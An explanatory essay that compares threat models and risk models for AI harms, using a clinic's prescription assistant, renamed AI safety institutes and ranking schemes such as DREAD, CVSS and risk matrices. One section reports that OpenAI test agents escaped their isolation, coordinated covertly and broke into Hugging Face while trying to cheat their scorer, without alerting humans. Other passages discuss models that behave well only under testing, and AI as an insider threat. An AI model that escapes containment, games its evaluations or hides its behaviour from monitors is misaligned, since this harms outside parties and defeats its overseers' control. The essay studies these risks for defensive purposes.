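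Qi and colleagues also found that one developer's technical report on its language models uses "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of those five in a discussion of AI security. The count shows which word the developer preferred, but it is weak evidence about what the developer worked on, because many AI researchers discuss attacks under the heading of safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* itself notes that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* included malicious use.

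### Looking for evidence of a bias

If threat modelling leads developers to focus on attackers, this might show in what they choose to study. Of the three threat models most common among major developers, two (biological weapons and cyberattacks) usually involve a person who intends harm. Broader lists of risks include many dangers that don't involve such a person. Chin's list of catastrophic risks includes environmental damage, and the problems that Qi and colleagues associate with safety include excessive reliance on AI and models that give overconfident answers. They mention the lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up.

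The comparison fits Khlaaf's argument, but it does not show that the method or the term caused the difference. Major developers publish policies on how they assess severe risks from their most capable models, and those risks exclude harms such as a fabricated court case. They can also test in a laboratory whether a model solves a hacking task, but they cannot quickly measure gradual dependence on AI. The law may also contribute. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company with no guardrails could be liable when its model causes harm, while one with good guardrails might escape liability if users deliberately bypassed them. A company might then have reason to treat harms as the work of attackers, whatever it calls its analysis. Developers also apply the term "threat model" to automated AI research, the third common threat model, even though it needs no attacker.

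In 2025, two governments renamed their AI safety institutes. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said its work "won't change".

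Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave more reasons in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He said that the new name matched what the public expected of such an organisation, that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. He also wrote that the country must not ignore risks from the models themselves, as opposed to risks from people who misuse them.

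The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that experts feared the government was moving from "safety" to "national security". One of them was Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

The US change followed on 3 June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The department said the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and would also look for hidden weaknesses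 in AI systems from rival countries.

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" and emphasised dangers from attackers. These changes give little support to the claim that words direct attention, because on the officials' account the policy came first and the British government chose a name to match it. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said that it had focused on security "from the start", when it was still called a safety institute. The US centre's new name did not contain the word "security". The centre's emphasis on "demonstrable" risks suggests that measurability played a part.

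The US centre's later history also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a name. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the reporter that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Any of these could affect what the centre studies more than its name does.

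All of this evidence is correlational. A checklist of attacks will plausibly turn up mostly attacks, because people tend to answer the questions they are given. There is less reason to think that the term "threat model" has the same effect on its own. "Red teaming" is also a security term, and it did not have this effect.

An experiment could separate the effect of the term from the effect of the checklist. Researchers could describe the clinic's assistant to several dozen teams, asking half for a "threat model" and half for a "risk model". Within each half, some teams would get a checklist of attacks and the rest a checklist of hazards. The researchers would then count the accidents and attacks each team found. If the term matters, these counts should differ between teams that had the same checklist but were given different terms. Neither Khlaaf nor Qi and colleagues report a test like this,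 and the officials who renamed the institutes did not cite one.

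## Hard cases: harm without an attacker, and AI as the attacker

So far the clinic has faced an accident with no attacker and an attack by a person. Some harms from AI fit neither pattern. A system can do damage even when everyone uses it properly and every part works, and an AI system can itself behave like an attacker. These cases make it harder to identify the adversary, what needs protecting, which method would reveal the danger in advance, and which safeguard would help.

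### Unequal treatment in ordinary use

Suppose the clinic tells its assistant to send a request back with a question whenever the patient's message is unclear. The rule is sensible and the assistant follows it. But patients who write in a second language receive far more questions, and each question delays their tablets by two days. These figures are invented:

| Patients | Requests a year | Sent back | Share |
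|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in their first language | 90,000 | 2,700 | 3% |
| Writing in a second language | 10,000 | 2,300 | 23% |
| All | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% |

If the managers allow the assistant to send back 5% of requests, it stays within that limit. There is no adversary, and every draft contains the right dose. STRIDE has no category for equal access to treatment, which is what needs protecting here. A fault tree would not help much either, because it starts from an event, and one group waiting longer than another is a pattern across many requests. Patients cannot see this pattern because each of them receives only a polite question. To find it, someone has to sort the records by language and compare the groups, which Khlaaf's list of protected characteristics would prompt an assessor to do.

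A risk model can hide the problem too. Suppose the clinic can afford only one improvement. Clearer instructions on the website would cut the share of first-language patients who face delays from 3% to 1%, preventing 1,800 delays. A translated form would cut the share of second-language patients who face delays from 23% to 8%, preventing 1,500. An analyst who counts only the total would choose the clearer instructions, and second-language patients would then be 23 times as likely as the others to face a delay, up from about eight times. Under Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk, the analyst can do better by entering each group as a separate scenario. The managers would still have to decide how many extra delays they would accept for the sake of equal treatment.

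Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the managers asked for. It would be a defect if they had required similar waits for every group. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) mentions "accidental algorithmic bias" as a risk that a single company or country can deal with. The clinic's pattern is accidental while nobody knows about it, but if the managers leave the rule unchanged after seeing the table, they are choosing to let the pattern continue.

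The law may require the model's provider to report such a pattern. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign it to report serious incidents in which their model led to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. They must report within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, and describe the affected group and the chain of events. But a provider may never learn of unequal waits unless a customer compares the groups.

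### Harm from many acceptable choices

Suppose 1,000 clinics can each save £50,000 a year by dismissing the staff who know how to handle prescriptions without an AI assistant. Each clinic's dismissals make such staff a little harder to find when an assistant breaks down, which costs every clinic £100 a year. A clinic that correctly assesses its own choice will compare a £100 loss with a £50,000 saving and dismiss its staff. If all 1,000 do so, each saves £50,000 but loses £100,000. A clinic that keeps its staff while the other 999 dismiss theirs gives up the saving and still loses £99,900.

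The harm in this example comes from the clinics' incentives, and nobody misuses an assistant. The AI policy researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this structural risk. They argue that people who sort risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm. Someone worried about misuse tries to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while someone worried about accidents tries to make an engineer more careful or competent. With a structural risk, changing any one person's behaviour makes little difference. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

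Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. Investigators found that the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off its emergency braking. Commentators had first blamed the vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. An analyst whose fault tree ended at "brake turned off" would recommend turning it on, but the engineers would still be under the same pressure. That pressure does not excuse the engineers, who could have left the brake on.

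Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a structural risk on the largest scale, in which humanity loses control through many small advances in AI, without a sudden takeover. They note that their scenario matches one from Critch and Russell, in which institutions automate to work faster and prefer to trade with other fully automated companies. In time, automated industries can sustain an economy without people, and humanity dies out. They also quote Paul Christiano's suggestion that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. A clinic can easily measure renewals per hour, but it would struggle to measure whether a worried patient can still find someone to talk to.

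Here, people's influence over the institutions they depend on needs protecting. An attack tree is no use without an attacker, and an event tree needs a starting event, which a gradual process may not have. The clinics' risk assessments would not reveal the danger either, because each clinic would correctly find only a small harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend involving social scientists and historians, many of whom study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

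*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for sharing the assumption that AI continues to advance without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs a defence, because governments and economies weakened by automation may no longer be able to pay for the data centres and power stations that further progress requires. Writing the scenario as an ordered chain of events would help, because it would require explaining how AI progress could continue through each stage of the damage.

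The safeguard has to apply to everyone at once. A regulator could require all 1,000 clinics to keep their trained staff, and each would be £50,000 a year better off than if all had dismissed them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that legislatures, agencies and courts can impose such rules within a country, although regulators often lack money and expertise. No such authority exists between countries, so governments have to agree on the problem and the limits, then find ways to monitor one another and punish violators. They have sometimes managed this, as with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

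### The AI system as a hostile insider

A misaligned AI system might harm an organisation from within, as a disloyal employee might. Security specialists call dangers from people inside an organisation insider threats, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* extends the term to hostile operations by AI models with access to sensitive resources. One of its examples is a model that copies its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, out of secure storage. The Commission avoided the term "threat modelling" for harm to society, but it counts the model itself among the threats to a company's security.

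*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, recommends that organisations treat AI models as insider risks wherever the stakes are high. Such models have privileged access and are increasingly able to act alone and against the organisation's wishes. The memo argues that this risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. It calls for the US government to adapt the measures it already uses for people, such as continuous evaluation and monitoring.

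For the clinic, this would mean giving the assistant only the records it needs for open requests, keeping its logs where it cannot edit them, and continuing to check its work after the first month. These precautions also guard against mistakes.

The main advantage of treating the assistant as an insider is that the clinic no longer relies on its behaving the same way when nobody is checking. Suppose the clinic sends it 500 test requests and it handles them all correctly. If errors occur at random, the managers can draw a useful conclusion. With a true error rate of 0.6%, the chance of 500 correct answers in a row would be

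0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 5%,

so the true rate is probably lower. But if the assistant can distinguish tests from real requests and behaves differently when it recognises one, the result reveals almost nothing about its ordinary work. The clinic would have to make the tests look like real requests, or check real drafts without warning.

The disadvantage is that the word "insider" suggests someone with a settled hostile aim. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), however, defines an "agentic insider threat" as an AI agent that acts against people's intentions because of a goal it acquired in training. It compares the agent to a loyal employee who has misunderstood what the organisation wants. In its standard form for describing threats, it lists the attacker's position as "None" and the attacker's knowledge as "N/A" for this case.

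The survey also claims that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, because by definition the agent behaves correctly under evaluation. This follows from the definition, but it doesn't show how many misaligned systems would fit it. Some may misbehave openly in tests, and a company that expects only careful deception could dismiss the misbehavior as a technical fault.

The cause also affects the remedy. A company can replace a dishonest employee, but if training produced the problem in a model, another copy of that model will have it too. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Investigating a motive is better than assuming one from the damage.

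### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which use tools and work through many steps on their own, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. Some agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

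Hugging Face had data and servers to protect from an outside attacker that looked for another route when one was blocked. An ordinary threat model suits this situation because cutting off access works whatever the attacker wants. OpenAI had a safety failure because its system had harmed someone else, and it had also failed to contain that system.

The agents behaved as adversaries without necessarily wanting to harm Hugging Face. METR found that they were mainly looking for ways to cheat on their tests. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they hoped to find out how the automated scorer worked. They expected it to check how they had reached their answers. METR believes that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate as saying that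 the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR found that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were exceeding their instructions, but rarely stopped. One agent declined to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued the intrusion. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. The agents' motives are therefore less certain than the fact that they communicated and broke in.

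OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains how the behaviour may have developed. In training, some agents had earned rewards by finding ways round obstacles, which made them more likely to do so again. The tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI added the standing instructions and software that accompany its products, models became far less likely to break into systems outside their task, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. These experiments were preliminary and run by OpenAI itself, but such a large change suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting and did not come only from a fixed hostile aim.

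OpenAI had some warning. In May, agents were already leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet without permission. In late June, an alert led staff to the message board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response, but says this is clearer in hindsight.

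Several methods could have helped before the attack. A data flow diagram of the test environment that treated the agents as possible attackers would have shown that the supposedly isolated agents all used the same internal service for software packages. They later communicated and reached the internet through that service. STPA might have drawn attention to the decision to resume testing on 7 July, which was unsafe if the people responsible did not know about the message board. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the board's significance at the time.

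A simple risk model that treated agents as independent could have been badly wrong. Suppose each of 20,000 agents, working alone, had a one-in-100,000 chance of finding a way out. An analyst would expect 0.2 escapes and about an 18% chance of at least one. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that agents share what they find, in which case a single escape can let out hundreds.

OpenAI's report has separate lessons for security and alignment. For security, the company is isolating its tests more strictly, adding overlapping controls so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them, and building tools to stop tests quickly. For alignment, it plans to reward models less often for exploiting loopholes and to train them on the harm agents can do to outsiders. It is also monitoring more of its models' written reasoning, and says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than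 a day before the break-in. Security measures can limit the damage whatever the agents are trying to do, while better training should make attempted break-ins less common.

### Whether to separate misuse from misalignment

The agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, but a criminal could have ordered similar agents to do it. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) argues that this difference is a poor basis for dividing threat models. As AI systems become more independent, a person who misuses one will increasingly give it a goal and leave it to work. What follows may look the same as when a misaligned system chooses the goal itself, with a difference only in "the very first bit", where the goal comes from.

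According to Ngo, developers use many of the same tools to monitor users for signs of misuse and AI systems for signs of misalignment. They look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model suddenly change its behaviour, and for models that behave well until they detect a chance to pursue another aim. In both cases, they need to find the inputs that cause the change. Hidden messages between AI systems also resemble jailbreaks, because one party sends a model something that makes it behave badly.

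He then argues that the choice of policy depends more on who is involved. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download could help terrorists build a biological weapon if they are the main danger, but if the main danger is governments, which will have such models anyway, an open release might help everyone else defend themselves. Misalignment also poses a different problem depending on whether the system is on a lone server, a company has released it to a million users, or a major military has deployed it widely.

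Ngo instead proposes studying "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power illegitimately. He thinks defenders will usually not need to know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

This is convincing for Hugging Face, which would have had to block the same intruders and repair the same weaknesses if a criminal had sent them. The best reply is that the first step matters a great deal for the developer. If a customer had ordered the attack, OpenAI could have closed the account and called the police, and would have had reason to check its customers more carefully. Since no customer had ordered it, OpenAI instead needed to find out which rewards had encouraged the behaviour and to remove or repair the impossible tasks, neither of which would deter a criminal.

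Ngo's category merges misuse with misalignment but still requires someone who is after power, so it also leaves out several of the cases here. OpenAI's agents took control of computers to get a passing score, but "seizing power" exaggerates that aim. The clinics that dismissed their staff and the assistant that asked too many questions were not trying to seize anything. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would keep misuse and accidents as categories and add a structural view, which covers the clinics' dismissals.

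His point about policy is still useful for anyone writing a risk scenario. "Misaligned AI attacks a company" is too vague to suggest a safeguard. The writer should add who runs the system, what it can access, who could shut it down, and whether a person gave the order.

### Where each concept works

A practical way to choose between a threat model and a risk model is to ask whether the source of the harm would look for a way around a safeguard. The clinic's assistant would not find new ways to delay second-language patients after the clinic translated its form, so the managers can use a risk model, as long as it has separate figures for each group. OpenAI's agents looked for other routes when a control stopped them, so a threat model suits them even though no human attacker sent them. OpenAI would also need a risk model to decide which tests are worth the danger.

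A regulator needs a risk model covering all 1,000 clinics to see that requiring trained staff is worthwhile. Once the rule exists, each clinic can save £50,000 by falsely claiming to have those staff, so the regulator also needs a threat model of how clinics might evade the rule.

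## Methods for ranking threats and safeguards

A team that has finished its threat model or risk model still has to decide which problem to deal with first. Michael Howard of Microsoft, who co-wrote the security handbook *Writing Secure Code*, advises teams to sort their threats from the highest risk to the lowest. He scores each threat from 1 to 10 for the damage it could do and again for how likely it is, then multiplies:

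risk = criticality × likelihood

Two careful teams can apply different methods to the same threats and end up with opposite priorities, as the clinic's dangers show. This counts against Howard's view that the choice of method is unimportant as long as the team is realistic and consistent.

A Microsoft guide from 2003 uses almost the same formula. It accepts that a near-certain nuisance (10 × 1) and an unlikely catastrophe (1 × 10) get the same score. It also warns that colleagues usually disagree about the ratings and recommends a scheme called DREAD to help them agree.

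### DREAD

DREAD breaks the rating into five questions. How much *damage* would the attack do? How easily could an attacker *reproduce* it? How easy is it to *exploit* the weakness? How many users would it *affect*? How easily could someone *discover* the weakness? In the guide's version, the team scores each answer from 1 to 3 and adds the scores:

DREAD = Da + R + E + A + Di

A total of 12 to 15 is high, 8 to 11 is medium, and 5 to 7 is low. The clinic's team might score two of its threats like this:

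| | Planted dose | Flood of false requests |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 3 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | 2 | 3 |
| Exploitability | 2 | 3 |
| Affected users | 1 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **11 (medium)** | **13 (high)** |

The flood ranks higher than the planted dose because it is easier to carry out and affects more people, even though it only delays tablets by an hour or two and the planted dose could kill a patient. The old dose in the record has no sensible score, since nobody exploits it.

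David LeBlanc of Microsoft, Howard's co-author, found the same fault in the original version of DREAD, which averaged five scores from 1 to 10. A well-known nuisance that scores 1 for damage and 10 for everything else averages 8.2. A flaw that "causes the heat death of the universe" but is hard to discover, scoring 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else, has the same average.

LeBlanc proposed a version with three levels for each question. The severity score runs from 1 to 5. It starts with damage, and the attack's reliability and the number of affected users can together add at most two points. The other two questions then raise the priority. This gives damage more weight, but the clinic's two threats still both score 3 for severity, and the flood still ranks first because it is easier to exploit. LeBlanc warned readers not to apply his system, or any other, without thinking, and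 said that his colleagues were not using it much.

The team also has to agree on what each number means. Shostack complained that DREAD adds up numbers without defining their scales, which makes a judgement look like the output of an algorithm. The 2003 guide does describe its three levels, but it rates the worst threats 1 in one place and 3 in another.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* asks what separates a 6 from a 7, which matters if a team fixes everything above 6.5. Discoverability is especially troublesome because it can rise from 1 to 10 overnight if someone publishes the flaw. On the original scale, that raises the average by 1.8, enough to move a score from 5.5 to 7.3 even though the software has not changed.

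### How Microsoft replaced it

Microsoft added DREAD to its process in 2002, according to slides by Shostack (2008). By 2008, the company had cut an eleven-step process to four steps, none of which was scoring. Microsoft also had separate rules for flaws that outsiders reported. According to *The DREAD Pirates*, these rules repeatedly clashed with DREAD scores, which led the company to adopt a "bug bar". In its developer magazine, Microsoft (2010) described DREAD as an earlier initiative and the bug bar as a requirement for its product teams.

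A bug bar ranks flaws by comparing them with described cases instead of scoring them. In Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, a server flaw is rated "critical" if it could let a worm spread through a network or let an attacker take over the server with nothing to prevent it. It is rated "important", one level lower, if the danger arises in an unusual set-up or if other protections could help. The clinic could write its own bug bar, in which any flaw that lets a patient's text change a dose is critical and any flaw that only delays a request is moderate. The planted dose would then rank above the flood. A bug bar settles many arguments in advance, but only about the kinds of flaws its writers thought of.

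Others still use DREAD. The University of Wisconsin's *DREAD Threat Modeling* teaches a version that adds five scores, each from 0 to 10. A member of a mailing list wrote that his company's testers got clear and consistent scores from DREAD. Shostack (2019) replied in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* that they must have added something to it, such as examples of what counts as a 3 or a 7. If he is right, the consistency comes from the examples, and the scheme has become more like a bug bar.

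Teams also differ over when to rate threats. In *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack recounts an exchange with Wendy Nather, who thinks no threat model is complete without probabilities. He agreed that they matter but asked whether a team should rate the same problem twice, once in the threat model and again when it sorts its bugs. Nather said yes, because at the design stage nobody has written the bugs yet. Rating threats at that stage suits the clinic, because it can still decide what the assistant may do.

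### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software flaw a score from 0 to 10. The basic score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how complex the attack is, whether it requires an account or a user's unwitting help, and how badly it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability. It measures severity and leaves out how many people want to attack a particular organisation, so a flaw gets the same score on a clinic's server as on a hobbyist's website, though CVSS has optional adjustments for local circumstances.

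Khlaaf objects that CVSS and DREAD rate vulnerabilities but do not model threats to a system's design, and also considers the scores from such schemes subjective. At the clinic, the design is the main problem. No single line of faulty code makes the assistant obey a planted message, so the clinic cannot rely on a single repair to remove the flaw.

In the mailing-list discussion that Shostack joined, the security specialist Dave Aitel summarised a paper on CVSS from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT's researchers objected to turning qualitative judgements into numbers, found that people apply the system inconsistently, and doubted that greater risks get higher scores. The last objection is the most serious, because the scores are meant to rank flaws. Still, if the clinic's technician has forty software updates to install, starting with those that fix flaws scoring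 above 9 is better than starting at random.

### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating in each cell. People use these grids to assess risks in areas such as terrorism, road building and climate change, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little rigorous research on whether they improve decisions.

Suppose the clinic measures severity by the number of days a patient is ill:

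| | Under 10 days | 10 to 100 days | Over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Over 10 times a year** | Medium | High | High |
| **1 to 10 times a year** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Under once a year** | Low | Low | Medium |

Patients receive the wrong tablets nine times a year and are ill for 90 days each time, so this error causes 810 days of illness a year. The clinic also loses 11 requests a year, each causing 11 days of illness, for a total of 121 days. The matrix rates the wrong tablets as medium and the lost requests as high, although the wrong tablets cause almost seven times as much illness. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells an example from Cox in which a matrix ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

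Cox also proved a theorem about when a matrix can agree with the underlying numbers, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains for project managers. It implies that a cell with the highest rating must not share an edge with a cell that has the lowest. If it did, some risks just inside the high cell would be smaller than some just inside the low one. The clinic's matrix meets this condition. Every danger rated high causes more than 100 days of illness a year, and every danger rated low causes fewer. The errors involve the medium ratings, and the central cell alone covers 10 to 1,000 days.

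A matrix may still be good enough for a first meeting to get a clinician and a technician to compare their worries. The managers should not use it to choose between two risks if they already have the figures, because the figures give the right order directly.

### The hazard risk index and the risk priority number

Khlaaf's hazard risk index, taken from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, is a risk matrix with more categories. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor), and frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). She gives the code 2B (critical and probable) to the program that misses skin cancer on darker skin.

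She describes the index as based on the product of probability and severity, but nobody can multiply 2 by B. The code is a label, and someone still has to decide whether a remote chance of death (1D) comes before a frequent minor injury (4A). The categories are also wide. In one of her examples, "occasional" (C) covers probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in ten. If a safeguard reduced the probability of an overdose from 9% to 0.2%, the assessor would calculate

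0.09 / 0.002 = 45

and find the overdose 45 times less likely, but its code would not change. An assessor who rates each hazard again after adding safeguards, as Khlaaf recommends, should therefore also record the estimate behind the code.

The risk priority number comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail. They usually score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply:

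RPN = S × O × D

A high detection score means that people are *unlikely* to notice the failure in time. The clinic's team might score its two routes to an overdose as follows:

- **Old dose:** 9 × 3 × 4 = 108
- **Planted dose:** 9 × 2 × 7 = 126

The planted dose ranks first because it is harder to notice. But suppose each extra occurrence point means an error happens ten times as often, and detection scores of 4 and 7 mean people miss 40% and 70% of errors. There are then ten old doses for every planted one. People miss an average of four of those ten, compared with 0.7 of a planted dose, so the old dose causes nearly six times as much harm as the planted dose despite ranking below it.

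The formula multiplies the scores as if they were quantities, but they are only ranks. An event with an occurrence score of 2 does not necessarily happen twice as often as one with a score of 1. A team could avoid this error by estimating frequencies and miss rates directly and multiplying those.

Khlaaf also objects that FMEA focuses on defects in individual parts, while a harm may arise from how several working parts interact. She would use FMEA only for components, within a wider assessment. The detection score is still a useful addition, because neither DREAD nor an ordinary risk matrix measures whether anyone would notice the problem in time.

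### Minimal cut sets

A team can use a fault tree to rank combinations of failures. A cut set is a group of events that together are enough to cause the harm at the top of the tree. It is minimal if removing any one event leaves a group that is no longer enough.

In the clinic's fault tree, a draft can be wrong because of an old entry (O), a planted instruction (P) or a mistake by the model (M). The patient gets the wrong dose only if the clinician (C) and the pharmacist (F) both miss it. With a plus sign for "or", the tree becomes:

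(O + P + M) × C × F = OCF + PCF + MCF

Each term on the right is a minimal cut set, and the team can rank these sets by how often they occur. By the earlier figures, OCF leads to five wrong doses a year and PCF to one every two years. C and F appear in all three sets, so a more careful clinician or pharmacist would reduce every kind of error, while a message filter would reduce only PCF.

Analysts also look for minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the harm. Suppose the team discovers that the clinician's screen and the pharmacist's printout both take the dose from the same outdated entry. Neither person would see a discrepancy, so telling them to be careful would not help. An old dose in the draft (O) would then be a minimal cut set on its own, and all 200 of the old doses drafted each year could reach patients, instead of five.

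The ranking covers only the events that the analyst put in the tree, and the multiplication gives the wrong result if the clinician and the pharmacist are busy on the same days. Attacks are also harder to rank because an attacker chooses which set to use. Howard suggests drawing the unlikely branches of a threat tree with dotted lines so that the team can prune them and focus on the rest. This saves time in a meeting, but the team should return to the dotted branches after blocking the others, because an attacker may then turn to them.

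### The step that most limits an attacker

An attacker has to complete every step, so an analyst can also rank the steps by how much each one holds the attacker back. The planted message succeeds in 50% × 40% × 25% = 5% of attempts. That rate would double if the attacker always found wording that worked, and it would be two and a half times as high if the clinician never caught a planted dose. It would be four times as high if the pharmacist never caught one, so the pharmacist is the bottleneck.

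Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI-assisted cyberattacks. In general, an AI system could add a lot of danger if it removes criminals' main obstacle, but adds little if it improves a step at which they already succeed. A developer can rank threats this way to decide which abilities to test for and where to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its policy requires further safeguards. Touzet and colleagues consider such scenario work helpful but incomplete, because each example tends to cover one kind of danger and seldom covers the whole path to harm.

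A bottleneck can also lie outside the chain of steps, such as in the number of attempts one person can make. If a program let one person send 1,000 planted messages a year instead of ten, the harm would rise a hundredfold even if no step became easier. A team that tested only whether AI could fool a pharmacist would miss this increase.

### From ranking threats to ranking safeguards

All these methods rank problems, but managers spend money on safeguards. *The DREAD Pirates* argues that a team needs to consider the cost of a repair as well as the severity of the flaw. A team may leave a flaw with the highest score unfixed if it belongs to a feature that customers depend on, such as macros in Microsoft Office. A wrong setting on cloud storage is so easy to correct that its score hardly matters. Wolters Kluwer, which has a commercial interest in risk management, recommends that teams spend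 less time debating whether a probability deserves a 3 or a 4, and instead map the possible accidents and check that the most important controls work.

Suppose the clinic is considering two safeguards, a filter that blocks suspicious messages and a check that compares each draft with the last dose a doctor set. The costs and success rates are invented. Without either safeguard, the clinic expects one serious harm a year from accidents and 0.1 from attacks. The managers can compare the two using

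cost per harm avoided = yearly cost / (expected harms × share prevented).

| | Message filter | Dose check |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | £30,000 | £110,000 |
| What it prevents | 90% of successful attacks | 80% of harms from accidents and attacks |
| Harms avoided a year | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| **Cost per harm avoided** | **£333,000** | **£125,000** |
| Harms avoided with ten times as many attacks | 0.9 | 1.6 |
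| **Cost per harm avoided with ten times as many attacks** | **£33,000** | **£69,000** |

At the original attack rate, the dose check is the better purchase even though it costs more. A team that ranked the planted dose first, based on its risk priority number, might have bought the filter and paid more than two and a half times as much for each harm avoided. This can happen because a severe threat may have no good safeguard, while a less dramatic problem has a cheap one.

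### When attackers respond

If attempts rise tenfold, from 10 a year to 100, the filter has the lower cost per harm. The filter and the dose check have equal cost per harm at 32 attempts a year, well inside the experts' earlier range of two to sixty. The managers could buy the dose check now and count suspicious messages to see whether attempts are approaching 32 a year.

The number of attempts also depends on what the clinic does. Attackers may give up if they learn that the dose check catches most planted doses, or send more messages if they learn that a neighbouring clinic has no check. They can also reword blocked messages to get past the filter. If half of the blocked messages eventually got through, the filter would stop only 45% of successful attacks, and each harm avoided would cost £667,000. The estimate for accidents does not depend on how attackers respond.

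### When safeguards overlap

The table treats each safeguard as if the clinic had no other. If the dose check is already in place, attacks at the original rate cause only 0.02 serious harms a year, and the filter would prevent 90% of those, or 0.018. The filter would cost about £1.7 million per serious harm avoided.

Even the figure of 0.018 is correct only if the filter works as well on the attacks that the check misses as it does on others. The filter prevents as few as 0.01 harms a year if both safeguards miss the same attacks, perhaps the ones that change a dose only slightly, and all 0.02 if they never miss the same attack. The managers could measure this overlap by sending both safeguards the same planted messages.

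Overlap also means that a manager who works down a ranked list can buy the wrong combination. Suppose attempts have risen tenfold and the managers would pay up to £150,000 to avoid one serious harm. They start with the filter because of its lower cost per harm. The dose check would then avoid another 0.88 harms at £125,000 each, so they buy that too:

| Purchase | Yearly cost | Harms avoided | Value at £150,000 each | Value minus cost |
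|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | £30,000 | 0.9 | £135,000 | £105,000 |
| Dose check only | £110,000 | 1.6 | £240,000 | £130,000 |
| Both | £140,000 | 1.78 | £267,000 | £127,000 |

The managers would have done slightly better with the dose check alone. Once the dose check is in place, adding the filter avoids only 0.18 further harms, at a cost of £167,000 per harm avoided, more than they were willing to pay. With only two safeguards, the managers can compare every combination. An AI developer with twenty possible safeguards has over a million combinations and will need to narrow them down first, for example by looking for safeguards that act on different cut sets.

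### Severe harms with unknown likelihood

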